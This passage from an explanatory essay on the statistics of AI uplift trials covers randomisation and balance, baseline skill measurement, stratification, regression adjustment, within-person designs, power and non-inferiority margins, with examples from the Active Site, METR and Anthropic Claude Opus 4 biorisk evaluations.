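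Senn's main reply is that valid inference doesn't require balance. The full text of *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2012) explains this with a game. Someone rolls a red die and then a black one, and a statistician has to give the probability that they add up to ten. Before either die is rolled, the answer is 1 in 12. If the statistician has seen the red die, the answer is zero when it shows three or less and 1 in 6 when it shows four or more. If someone has rolled the red die but kept it hidden, the answer is 1 in 12 again. The statistician can answer correctly just by knowing how likely each value is, even though the hidden die can't show its average value of 3.5.

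The red die stands for what participants bring to the trial, and the black die for what the treatment adds. In the trial of ten, nobody can see which four people are capable, but a researcher can still count the ways to split the group into two arms of five. If AI does nothing, the AI arm finishes at least 40 points ahead in 66 of the 252 splits, which is the 26% chance given earlier for the Los Alamos result. That figure already includes every split in which the AI arm got more than its share of capable people.

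The standard error, an estimate of how far the result typically falls from the true effect, includes the same allowance. Senn points out that the usual calculation would be wrong if researchers knew that the arms were balanced. His example in *Indefinite irrelevance* (2013) is a trial in which each patient took both treatments. Analysing the data as if they came from two separate groups makes the confidence interval too wide, because it allows for differences between patients that could not have affected the comparison. The same would happen if all ten people in the invented trial did the task both with and without AI. Leaving practice effects aside, four would succeed each time, so the gap would always be zero, but the formula for separate arms would still give a standard error of 22 points.

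Deaton and Cartwright accept this part of Senn's argument and cite his paper as a particularly clear statement of it. They say the great achievement of Ronald Fisher, who introduced randomisation into experiments, was to provide a basis for calculating the uncertainty. Fisher did not claim to have made the groups equal, and he warned experimenters that they would be shocked by how uneven a random draw can be. Senn's 2020 essay, *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, makes much the same point in its title. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Senn defends the stated margin of error, while Deaton and Cartwright warn that the margin may be very wide and that researchers often calculate it badly.

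If an uplift trial finds that AI has a statistically significant effect, the mere possibility that the AI arm was more skilled is a weak objection, because the significance calculation already allows for it. Evidence that the AI arm actually was more skilled is a stronger objection, because the analysis then has to take that known difference into account.

### Trials of 10, 100 and 150 people

Senn's argument depends on calculating the margin of error correctly, which is harder in small trials. With ten people, four of them capable, the usual 95% interval excludes zero in only the 12 most lopsided of the 252 possible splits. That is a false alarm rate of 4.8%, close to the intended 5%, so his claim holds even in a trial this small. But the estimate is imprecise. When the capable people split evenly and the observed gap is zero, the interval runs from about −61 to +61 points, so the trial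 can rule out only effects larger than that.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their pilot that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, partly because participants vary so much in aptitude and motivation. But the count of splits takes this variation into account, so the test is valid in their study, though not very informative.

Very uneven skill does not invalidate the calculation either. Suppose nine of ten people each solve one problem, the tenth solves 21, and AI again does nothing. The arm with the prodigy averages five problems and the other arm averages one, so every possible random assignment misestimates AI's effect by four problems in one direction or the other. But the standard error is also four, so a researcher would never mistake the gap for a clear effect. With 50 people per arm and only one prodigy, the gap and the standard error both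 fall to 0.4.

Highly uneven *effects* are a bigger problem. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of a treatment that had an average effect of zero in the wider population but helped a few people enormously. A standard test wrongly found a nonzero average effect 14% of the time with 25 people per arm, and 6% of the time with 500 per arm. Many of these errors arose when the people who would have gained most landed in the control arm. Their gains never appeared, the treatment arm's results clustered tightly, and the treatment seemed to do harm. Some errors also arose because the average effect in the sample differed from that in the population. AI could plausibly have such uneven effects on an open-ended measure, such as the number of challenges solved. On a pass-or-fail task, each person can contribute at most one success, so a single person can't distort the result as much.

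However, rare success causes a similar problem. If a trial has 100 people in two arms of 50, and only four would succeed with or without AI, one arm will have at least three times as many successes as the other in 62% of random assignments. In 12% of assignments, all four successes will be in the same arm, giving success rates of 8% and 0%. That difference is statistically significant under the usual formula, so the false alarm rate is 12% when it should be 5%.

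Counting the splits directly, a method called Fisher's exact test, avoids the error. A split of four to nil, in either direction, happens in 12% of draws, which is too often to call significant. But as Deaton and Cartwright point out, the method tests whether AI affected anyone at all, rather than whether its average effect is zero. If AI helped some people and hindered equally many others by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but the assumption behind the count, that AI affected no one, would be false.

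Success was rare in the Active Site trial, with only nine finishers. Hong and colleagues had planned to compare the arms with a z-test, which relies on an approximation that is poor when few people succeed. They switched to Fisher's exact test before learning who had been in which arm. The 76% quoted earlier comes from that test. It is the share of draws that would put at least four of the nine finishers in the AI arm if AI made no difference. Under the same assumption, the original one-sided z-test would have shown a benefit in 8.6% of draws, well above its nominal 5%, compared with only 1.8% for the exact test. The switch made a false positive less likely, but it also made a real benefit harder to detect.

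Ratios are unreliable with so few finishers. If nine participants finish and the AI has no effect, one arm will have at least twice as many finishers as the other in about 49% of random assignments. Headlines would then say that the AI had doubled or halved a dangerous capability, although the typical gap between the arms is only about 4 percentage points.

### Why testing for baseline differences doesn't help

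Many trial reports include a table of participants' traits at the start of the trial, with a p-value for the difference between the arms on each trait. Readers tend to take a column of non-significant values as proof that the arms were comparable. Deaton and Cartwright quote the statistician Colin Begg's objection that such a test examines a hypothesis "that is known to be true", namely that any difference arose by chance. If researchers really did assign people at random, a significant result can only be a false positive.

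Hong and colleagues ran more than two dozen of these tests on their full sample. The smallest p-value was about 0.21, and they describe the arms as well balanced. Yet 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm. The test covered all levels of education together and gave a p-value of 0.256. A test of bachelor's degrees alone would give about 0.03, but this is not evidence that the randomisation was faulty, because anyone who searches dozens of rows for the largest gap should expect to find one like it.

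The tests can be useful if there is reason to suspect that someone tampered with the assignment or that the software failed. In the Active Site trial, the public source of random numbers makes that unlikely. However, participants answered the "baseline" survey questions at the fifth session, after starting work in their assigned arms. Their degrees can't have changed by then, but their opinions of how useful language models are might have. Begg's objection doesn't apply to those opinions, because a difference between arms might be an effect of the assignment.

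The effect of a chance imbalance depends on its size and on how strongly the trait predicts success. In the AI arm, 15 of 77 people had at least a bachelor's degree, against 7 of 76 in the control arm, a difference of about 10 percentage points. If graduates were 10 points more likely to finish the core sequence, this imbalance would have raised the AI arm's completion rate by about one point. That rate was still 1.4 points below the control arm's, so correcting for the imbalance would make AI look slightly worse. On a 30-point scale of prior biology experience, the AI arm averaged 5.0 and the control arm 4.4, a smaller gap than the 0.75 or so that random assignment alone would typically produce.

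Neither trait may have mattered much. Hong and colleagues found that, within the control arm, nonverbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture but biology experience did not. Their tables of baseline traits omit nonverbal reasoning, so the reassuring p-values there don't show whether the arms were balanced on the measured trait with the best evidence of relevance.

An imbalance in skill can distort a trial's result even when it is not statistically significant. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each arm, with 24 skilled people in the AI arm and 16 in the control arm. The p-value for this difference is about 0.10, so a researcher who relied on the test would ignore it. If skilled people succeed 60% of the time and unskilled people 10%, and AI has no effect, we would expect 17 successes in the AI arm and 13 in the control arm. This 8-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the chance imbalance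 in skill, and it disappears when the researcher compares participants of the same skill level.

Adjusting for skill here is not an admission that randomisation failed. Before anyone knew how the skilled people had fallen, the unadjusted comparison was unbiased and its margin of error was fair. Once the researcher knows, the average over all possible draws is no longer the relevant one, just as 1 in 12 is the wrong answer for a statistician who has seen the red die. Senn's own example is an asthma trial in which one arm has more patients on steroids. Patients on steroids form one fair trial and the rest form another, and an analyst can combine the two. (As with the estimand, researchers should choose the traits before they see the outcomes.)

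Worrall claimed that everyone agrees no conclusion should be drawn from a trial with a clear baseline imbalance, and that classical statisticians would randomise again. Senn rejects both claims. In most medical trials, randomising again is impossible because patients arrive over months and some finish before others start. That practical argument is weaker for uplift trials, since Hong and colleagues randomised all 153 participants in one batch. They could have measured skill first and used it when assigning participants to groups.

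### Would 100 experts be enough?

Most laboratory uplift trials recruit novices, partly because experts vary so widely in skill. A recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts, so it is hard to know what to compare them with. One suggestion is to recruit about 100 experts, since randomisation would then deal with even a wide range of ability.

Random assignment makes the comparison unbiased whether the trial has 100 experts or ten. A wide range of ability also need not make a pass-or-fail trial less precise. Suppose 40% of experts succeed without AI. With 50 people per arm, chance alone gives the difference in success rates between the arms a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. That figure is practically the same whether 40 of the experts always succeed and 60 always fail, or all 100 are equally able and each has a 40% chance of success.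 In the varied group, though, researchers could remove much of this noise by using a good measure of skill taken beforehand.

When results are graded, such as marks for a written plan, differences in participants' skill make the estimated effect less precise. If experts' marks are twice as spread out as novices', a trial of experts has twice the standard error of a trial of novices of the same size, and needs four times as many people to be equally precise.

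Whether 100 experts are enough therefore depends on how large an effect researchers need to detect. With a 40% success rate, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 40% to 80%. But if AI adds only 10 points, which could matter a lot among people who are already capable, the trial would usually fail to distinguish the gain from no effect. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 experts.

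## How can design and analysis reduce the influence of skill?

Differences in skill between participants widen a trial's margin of error. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by measuring skill beforehand and using the measurement to form the arms, adjust the results, or both. They can also have each person work both with and without AI.

### Measuring skill before assignment

Researchers have to measure skill before participants start the assigned work, because access to AI may change the measurement. For example, if a week of AI help raises people's scores on a laboratory quiz, researchers who then compare participants with equal scores remove part of the benefit they set out to measure.

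In the Active Site trial, the micropipetting exercise that everyone began with could have served as a baseline test of manual ability if they had done it before assignment. They did it afterwards, and people with AI needed a median of five attempts to succeed, against eight in the control arm. The trial also included a nonverbal reasoning test, but only at the end, and 26 of the 153 participants did not take it. Average scores were close, at 114.4 in the AI arm and 115.5 in the control arm. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people who did not take the test may have differed from those who did.

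*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring domain expertise and proficiency with AI before randomisation. Data from Hong and colleagues suggest measuring reasoning as well, since it predicted success in cell culture within the control arm. Across both arms, the odds of success were 1.9 times as high for each additional standard deviation of reasoning score (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). The odds ratios were only 1.02 for self-reported biology experience and 1.05 for self-reported experience with language models.

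The trial had excluded anyone with much hands-on experience, so expertise varied too little to predict much. It would probably matter far more in a trial that mixed students with professional virologists. A short version of the main task may be the best baseline test, since it draws on the same mix of knowledge and ability. For a hacking trial, that could be two or three easier challenges.

Researchers can narrow differences in skill as well as measure them. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models before randomisation. The trial therefore estimated the effect of AI on people with some training in using it.

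### Stratifying and matching

In stratified randomisation, researchers sort participants into groups by skill, called strata, and randomise each group separately. The previous section described a trial of 100 people in which 24 of the 40 skilled participants ended up in the AI arm by chance, which produced a false gap of 8 percentage points. Stratification would have put 20 in each arm. If 60% of skilled people and 10% of unskilled people succeed, stratification reduces the standard error from 9.2 points to 7.7. Without it, the researchers would need 140 participants to get the same standard error.

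The draw within each stratum must assign nearly equal numbers to the two arms. Tossing a coin for each person would have the same effect as not stratifying. One solution is to randomise in blocks, so that of every four people in a stratum, two go to each arm in random order. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 participants, which includes every randomised hazard trial described so far. The analysis must also account for the strata, or the reported interval will be wider than necessary.

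Active Site stratified participants by whether they came to the morning or the afternoon session. Hong and colleagues explain that this was purely logistical, because the arms worked in separate spaces and each session needed enough workstations. It would have helped to balance skill only if morning and afternoon participants differed in skill. OpenAI's 2024 study of attack plans is a better example because it assigned biologists and students separately, so neither arm could end up with most of the doctorates. The biologists in one arm could still be more skilled than those in the other.

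Matching is a finer version of the same idea. Researchers rank participants by skill, pair neighbours and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets AI. In a tiny trial, this needs a very accurate skill test. The earlier example had ten people, four of them capable, and AI had no effect, yet chance produced a gap of at least 40 points in 52% of draws. If a test ranks the four capable people at the top, every pair is evenly matched and the gap is always zero. But if the test swaps the fourth and fifth people, two of the five pairs contain one capable and one incapable person, and a 40-point gap appears half the time.

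Five pairs are also too few for a convincing result, because the same arm would do better in all five about 6% of the time by luck.

### Adjusting the results for skill

Researchers can also correct for skill after the trial, using regression. Let Y be the outcome, Z be 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, and X be the baseline score. The standard equation is

Y = α + τZ + βX + error

where β is the change in outcome for each extra point of baseline skill and τ is the effect of AI. Fitting the equation gives

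adjusted effect = gap in outcomes − β × gap in baseline skill

Suppose the AI arm's attack plans score 6 marks higher than the control arm's, but its members scored 4 points higher on the baseline test. If each baseline point is worth half a mark, the adjusted effect is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 marks.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between baseline score and outcome within each arm. In a large trial, if skill matters equally in both arms,

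variance of adjusted estimate ≈ (1 − ρ²) × variance of unadjusted estimate

| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Reduction in interval width | 100 participants are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 196 |

Adjusting for a baseline test that correlates 0.5 with the outcome improves precision as much as recruiting a third more participants, and a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the effective sample. In an eight-week trial, an hour of testing costs much less than recruiting that many more people.

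Gains this large are less likely when the outcome is pass or fail and few people pass. Suppose a test divides participants into an upper and a lower half. If 75% of the upper half and 25% of the lower half succeed, the correlation between test half and success is 0.5. If 10% and 2% succeed, it is only about 0.17, even though the upper half is five times as likely to succeed. Adjusting for the test then reduces the variance by 3%, which is equivalent to adding four or five participants to a trial of 153. Adjustment would therefore probably have done little for Active Site's main outcome. For cell culture, where most people succeeded, the reasoning score's correlation with success was roughly 0.3, so adjusting for it is equivalent to adding about 10% more participants.

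### Freedman's criticism and Lin's reply

Regression adjustment is common, but Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, objected that random assignment does not justify its equation. The equation assumes AI has the same effect on everyone, but real effects vary from person to person. He showed that the adjusted estimate is therefore slightly biased, although the bias shrinks as the trial grows.

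The other problems he found can persist in large trials. Adjustment can make the estimate less precise, and the usual formula can misstate the margin of error. In one of his examples, with three treatments, the formula overstated the variance by a third. When he changed only the spread of results under the treatment left out of the comparison, the formula understated the variance by a sixth.

Suppose 20 people have AI and 80 do not. Each extra point of baseline skill adds one mark to the outcome for people without AI but makes no difference for people with it. By chance, the AI arm averages 4 points higher at baseline.

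The AI arm needs no correction, because skill does not affect its results. The control arm's average skill is 0.8 points below the average of all 100 people, so its mean outcome is 0.8 marks too low and the observed gap is 0.8 marks too large. But the standard equation uses a single skill slope for everyone, which comes out at about 0.8 because 80% of participants are in the control arm. Multiplying that slope by the 4-point skill difference between the arms subtracts 3.2 marks, which is 2.4 too many and leaves the adjusted result further from the truth than the unadjusted one.

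Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, replied that in sufficiently large trials these problems are either minor or easy to fix. The solution is to let skill matter by a different amount in each arm:

Y = α + τZ + β(X − X̄) + γZ(X − X̄) + error

Here X̄ is the average baseline score of everyone in the trial, and γ is the difference between the two slopes. In the example, β is 1 and γ is −1, so the equation subtracts only the necessary 0.8 marks. Lin proved that, in large samples, this version is at least as precise as the unadjusted comparison. A different formula for the standard error, the "sandwich" estimator, gives confidence intervals that are either accurate or somewhat too wide.

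With two arms of equal size, even the single slope does no harm in large samples. If 50 people in the example had AI and 50 did not, the single slope would be 0.5, which gives the right correction of 0.5 × 4 = 2 marks. The equation corrects one arm too much and the other too little, and the errors cancel.

Lin uses an old problem about leaves to explain why adjustment works. A researcher wants to know the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area is slow, so he measures it for a few randomly chosen leaves and weighs every leaf on the plant. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, he raises his estimate of the average area. He doesn't have to assume that area rises in a straight line with weight. Each arm of a trial is likewise a random sample of all the participants, and the baseline score corresponds to the leaf's weight.

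*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents Lin's equation as resolving part of Freedman's critique. The equation's guarantee requires each arm to be much larger than the number of traits in the equation, so it doesn't cover very small trials. Active Site's arms of 76 and 77 people were large enough for one or two traits, while the Los Alamos pilot, with five people per arm, was too small for even one.

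Lin's equation also shows why proficiency with AI is a less useful baseline measure than it may seem, because it may predict success in the AI arm but is unlikely to predict much in the control arm. With arms of equal size, adjusting for a trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in one arm and none in the other reduces the variance by only about 6%, compared with 25% if the correlation is 0.5 in both.

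Adjustment also gives researchers more room to choose a convenient result. With five candidate traits, there are 32 possible sets to adjust for, including none. Lin considers this danger and the transparency of a simple comparison the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates, and agrees with Freedman that researchers should present the unadjusted rates first. Researchers can limit the danger by fixing both the traits and the equation in advance. Hong and colleagues registered an unadjusted test as their main analysis. Because so few people finished, they probably lost little by not adjusting.

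### Why adjustment changes an odds ratio

As the first section showed, splitting participants by skill can change an odds ratio even without confounding. Adjusting for skill has the same effect, and the change is larger when skill has more influence on success. Suppose half the participants are unskilled and half are skilled. Without AI, the unskilled participants succeed 10% of the time and the skilled participants 60% of the time. AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 in both groups.

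| Group | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 4 |
| Skilled | 60% | 85.7% | 25.7 points | 4 |
| Everyone | 35% | 58.2% | 23.2 points | 2.6 |

The odds ratios of 4 within each group and 2.6 overall are both correct. Participants have either a 10% or a 60% chance of success, and an odds ratio of 4 adds fewer points to either than the 33 it would add to a 35% chance. The overall success rate therefore rises from 35% to 58%, not 68%. Unlike the odds ratio, the overall risk difference is the average of the two groups' differences.

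Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. A reader who sees the estimate rise from 2.6 to 4 after adjustment may wrongly conclude that an imbalance in skill had been hiding part of the effect. Two trials with identical participants and results can also yield different odds ratios if only one analysis adjusts for skill.

Researchers can avoid the confusion by using the adjusted model to predict each participant's chance of success with AI and without it, then comparing the two averages. Hong and colleagues did something similar with their Bayesian model, which works in odds. They simulated results for each participant and task, then used these to calculate risk ratios.

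### Why random effects do not balance the arms

That Bayesian model also included a "random effect" for each participant, a number that represents how able the person is in general. In simplified form,

log-odds of success = task difficulty + AI effect × Z + personal ability

The ability term considerably improved the model's predictions of held-back results. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the chosen version scored −309 and the equivalent without the term scored −363, where higher is better. This fits the earlier observation that success was concentrated in the same few people.

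The model does not correct for an imbalance in skill between the arms. Suppose AI has no effect, but by chance the AI arm is more skilled and its members pass three of the five tasks on average, while control participants pass two. The model estimates ability only from these same results and assumes that average ability is the same in both arms, so it attributes most of the gap to AI. A baseline test could reveal the imbalance because participants take it before anyone has AI.

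Random effects are still useful because they stop the analysis from treating five results from one person as results from five people. They can do more to reduce the influence of skill when each person works both with and without AI, because the analysis can then compare that person's results under the two conditions.

### Giving each person both conditions

In a randomised within-person design, each participant does some tasks with AI and others without, and chance decides which. The ten people in Zhang and colleagues' study also worked both ways, but a fixed rule decided which tasks they did with AI. If everyone does one task with AI and one without, and a person's two results have a correlation of 0.5, then 40 participants give the same precision as 160 split equally between two arms, provided nothing learned on one task affects the other.

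METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the 2025 trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be faster. Because every programmer worked both with and without AI, the slowdown could not have come from assigning slower programmers to use AI. Harder tasks could still have been assigned to AI by chance, so METR adjusted for how long the programmers had predicted each task would take.

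METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design. In a follow-up study, some programmers had refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. They held these back before tasks were randomised, so the comparison on the remaining tasks was not biased, but AI probably helped less on those tasks than on the ones held back. Researchers running a hazard trial can prevent participants from selecting tasks this way by setting the tasks themselves.

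The order of the conditions also has to be random. In Meta's CyberSecEval 3, everyone attempted a hacking challenge without AI and then a different one with it. Suppose AI adds 5 points to a score and practice adds 10. In that fixed order, people would score 15 points higher with AI. If half of them had AI first, that half would score 5 points lower with AI, because the practice would help them on the later challenge, without AI. The average over both halves is (15 − 5) / 2 = 5 points, the true effect. Researchers should also vary which challenge comes with AI, so that they don't mistake an easier challenge for uplift.

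### When learning carries over

Randomising the order does not solve the problem if people keep what AI teaches them. Someone who has learned from AI how to keep cells alive still knows how after losing access. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour from repeated use.

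Suppose people do two tasks, with a separate coin toss for each. On the first task, 30% succeed with AI and 10% without it. On the second, success also depends on whether they had AI before:

| AI on the first task? | Second task with AI | Second task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 20% |
| No | 30% | 10% |

On the second task, people who had AI throughout would succeed 40% of the time and people who never had it 10% of the time, a difference of 30 points. But because a coin toss assigns AI access separately for each task, both groups on the second task include some people who had AI on the first and some who didn't. The average success rate on the second task is 35% with AI and 15% without it, so the measured difference is only 20 points.

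Wang and Baiocchi divide the full 30 points into an immediate effect of 20, from having AI for the first time, and a "habituation" effect of 10, from having used it before. They define a separate "skilling" effect as the change in unaided performance after using AI, which here is a gain of 10 points. The skilling effect would be negative if people came to depend on AI and did worse once they lost it, and a trial that randomised each task could then exaggerate the benefit of continuous access. Wang and Baiocchi prove that randomising each task gives a biased estimate of that benefit whenever results steadily improve or steadily worsen with the amount of earlier exposure to AI.

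Their alternative gives some people AI throughout and others none, while the rest gain or lose access at different times. It can estimate all four effects, but it divides participants into many groups. Eight weekly periods would require 16 patterns of access, or about ten people per pattern in a trial the size of Active Site's. The formal results also assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision. A chatbot does not work that way, although Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concepts to apply.

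If researchers only want the overall effect of having AI, giving each person AI for the whole trial or not at all is more efficient. For long laboratory tasks, this favours separate arms, stratified by a skill test given before randomisation. When the problems are short and unrelated, less carries over from one condition to the next, so researchers can more safely give each person both conditions in random order.

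## What does a finding of no significant difference establish?

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with AI having no effect. They may also be compatible with AI having a large effect, but readers can't determine this from the p-value alone. In the Active Site trial, four people finished the core laboratory sequence with AI and five finished it without, and the p-value was 0.76. A p-value is calculated by assuming that AI has no effect, so this result doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that AI has no effect.

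RAND's 2024 comparison of attack plans found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but Gupta and colleagues note that it had only 15 teams, so it could easily have missed even a substantial effect. To judge what a trial rules out, a reader needs to know which effects it was large enough to detect and which lie outside its confidence interval.

### How the Active Site trial lost power

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect, and how many people succeed without AI.

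Hong and colleagues chose their sample size using pilot simulations. They assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, and that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production. These assumptions implied that 18.8% would finish all three tasks without AI. Similar assumptions for the AI arm gave 40.4%. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference.

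The assumption about cell culture was close, since 55% of the control arm succeeded. But only 18% managed cloning and 12% managed virus production, which meant that far fewer people than expected finished the sequence. The table shows how power falls as the completion rate falls, using the one-sided z-test the team originally planned.

| Scenario | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Risk ratio | Power |
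|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 | 90% |
| The forecasters' predictions | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 | about 76% |
| The planned ratio, at the control rate that occurred | 6.6% | 14.1% | about 7.5 points | 2.15 | about 45% |

In the last row, AI still more than doubles the completion rate, yet the trial would miss the effect more than half the time. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated after the trial that its power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of finishing and 73% if it tripled them. The z-test gives figures close to these, but with Fisher's exact test, which the team used instead, the 36% drops to about 23%.

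Statisticians often object to calculating power after a trial, because a calculation based on the observed effect only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating power for fixed odds ratios of 2 and 3. But their calculation depends on the control arm's 6.6% completion rate, which is based on only five people finishing.

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. With five finishers in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, but with none in the control arm it would have needed only five. A very hard task therefore makes it easier to detect a given percentage-point gain but harder to detect a given ratio between the two arms' success rates.

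This complicates Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to use tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. They are right that there is no room for AI to help if most of the control arm succeeds, but such a hard task is informative only if AI enables a fair number of people to complete it. In the Active Site trial, few people finished in either arm.

### Percentage points and ratios give different answers

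The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. It includes the planned ratio of 2.15, so the trial has not excluded the relative effect that it was designed to find. The risk difference gives another answer. The textbook formula for its 95% interval is

(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 ]

which comes to −1.4 ± 7.5, or −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points. This excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points by a wide margin.

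The formula is unreliable when only nine people succeed, so it is worth checking with a method suited to small counts. Newcombe's method starts with a separate interval for each arm, calculated in a way that can't go below zero. (These are called Wilson intervals, and Hong and colleagues used them for their own completion rates.) The AI arm's interval is 2.0% to 12.6% and the control arm's is 2.8% to 14.5%. The upper limit for the difference combines the distance from the AI arm's rate up to its upper limit with the distance from the control arm's rate down to its lower limit:

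−1.4 + √[ (12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)² ] = +6.9 points

The lower limit, calculated the opposite way, is −9.9 points. The interval is slightly wider than before but still excludes both the planned 21.6 points and the 15 points that forecasters expected.

The ratio and the percentage-point difference are consistent. A ratio of 2.15 means a gain of 21.6 percentage points if 18.8% of people finish without AI, but only 4.6 points if 4% do, and the data are compatible with a true control rate of 4%. So the trial shows that AI did not enable an extra fifth of these novices to finish in eight weeks, though AI may still have doubled the small share who could.

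Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. If 1,000 similar people attempted the sequence, a gain of 6.9 percentage points would mean 69 more successes. Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is fair when the effect is measured in percentage points but too strong when it is measured as a ratio. Active Site's summary for general readers gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the interval from the team's pooled Bayesian model and is narrower than the interval from the completion counts alone.

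### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes that a treatment does nothing until the data show otherwise. This makes sense for a new drug, because the company selling it has to prove that it works. But a developer that wants to show its model is safe benefits from weak evidence under the same test, because recruiting fewer people makes a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely.

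The framework that Gupta and colleagues developed for Amazon puts the burden of proof, as usual, on showing that there is an effect, and uplift counts as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. In their own study of attack plans, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. That result alone doesn't rule out material uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To rule it out, they would need to show that even the upper end of the plausible range of uplift was too small to matter.

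Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should reverse the usual priorities and guard more against false negatives than false positives. They want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. If the result is not significant, researchers should then test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

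To test whether uplift is small enough to dismiss, researchers first choose a margin M, the smallest uplift that would matter. They assume that uplift is at least M and reject that assumption only if the upper confidence limit is below M. An equivalence test also checks the lower limit, to show that the effect is small in both directions. A safety decision rarely needs this second check, since a model that makes attackers less successful is not a threat. The closest medical equivalent is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

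Hong and colleagues didn't register a margin, so the following table only illustrates the method. It uses the upper ends of the 95% intervals for the core sequence.

| Possible effect of AI | Upper limit | Do the data exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 21.6 points | 6.9 points | Yes |
| Adds 15 points | 6.9 points | Yes |
| Adds 5 points | 6.9 points | No |
| Multiplies completion by 5 | 2.62 | Yes |
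| Multiplies completion by 2.8 | 2.62 | Yes, narrowly |
| Multiplies completion by 2 | 2.62 | No |

If one more participant in the AI arm had finished, the upper limit for the ratio would have been about 3.1, too high to exclude an effect of 2.8.

Excluding small ratios takes a large trial. If AI has no effect and a share p of people succeed in each arm, the number needed per arm for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of M is roughly

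2 × (1 − p)/p × [ (1.96 + 1.28) / ln M ]²

If 6.6% of people complete the task, a trial needs about 620 people per arm to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, and about 280 to rule out a 2.8-fold increase. If 30% completed it, about 100 per arm would be enough to rule out a doubling. Choosing an easier task or allowing more time can therefore help as much as recruiting hundreds more people.

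The choice of margin matters just as much. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect of concern. From a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 53 people per arm to detect that increase with 95% power, and about 530 per arm to detect a doubling.

Uplift expressed as a ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds. One proposal is to treat that result as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability. When success is rare, the warning would often be false. Suppose 1% of people succeed with or without AI, and each arm has about 76 people. In about a quarter of trials, nobody in the control arm would succeed but at least one person in the AI arm would. An upper confidence limit for the control arm's success rate would show that the true rate might not be zero.

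### How Anthropic used uplift thresholds in 2025

Anthropic published numerical thresholds with the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In the models' system card, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

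Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Other evidence also contributed to that conclusion. Outside specialists who questioned the model found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and Opus 4 did much better than an earlier model on long virology tasks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the safeguards as "a precautionary and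 provisional action".

The decision followed from the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic introduced the safeguards, it explained that the policy required them if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. An ordinary significance test has no such rule for uncertain results.

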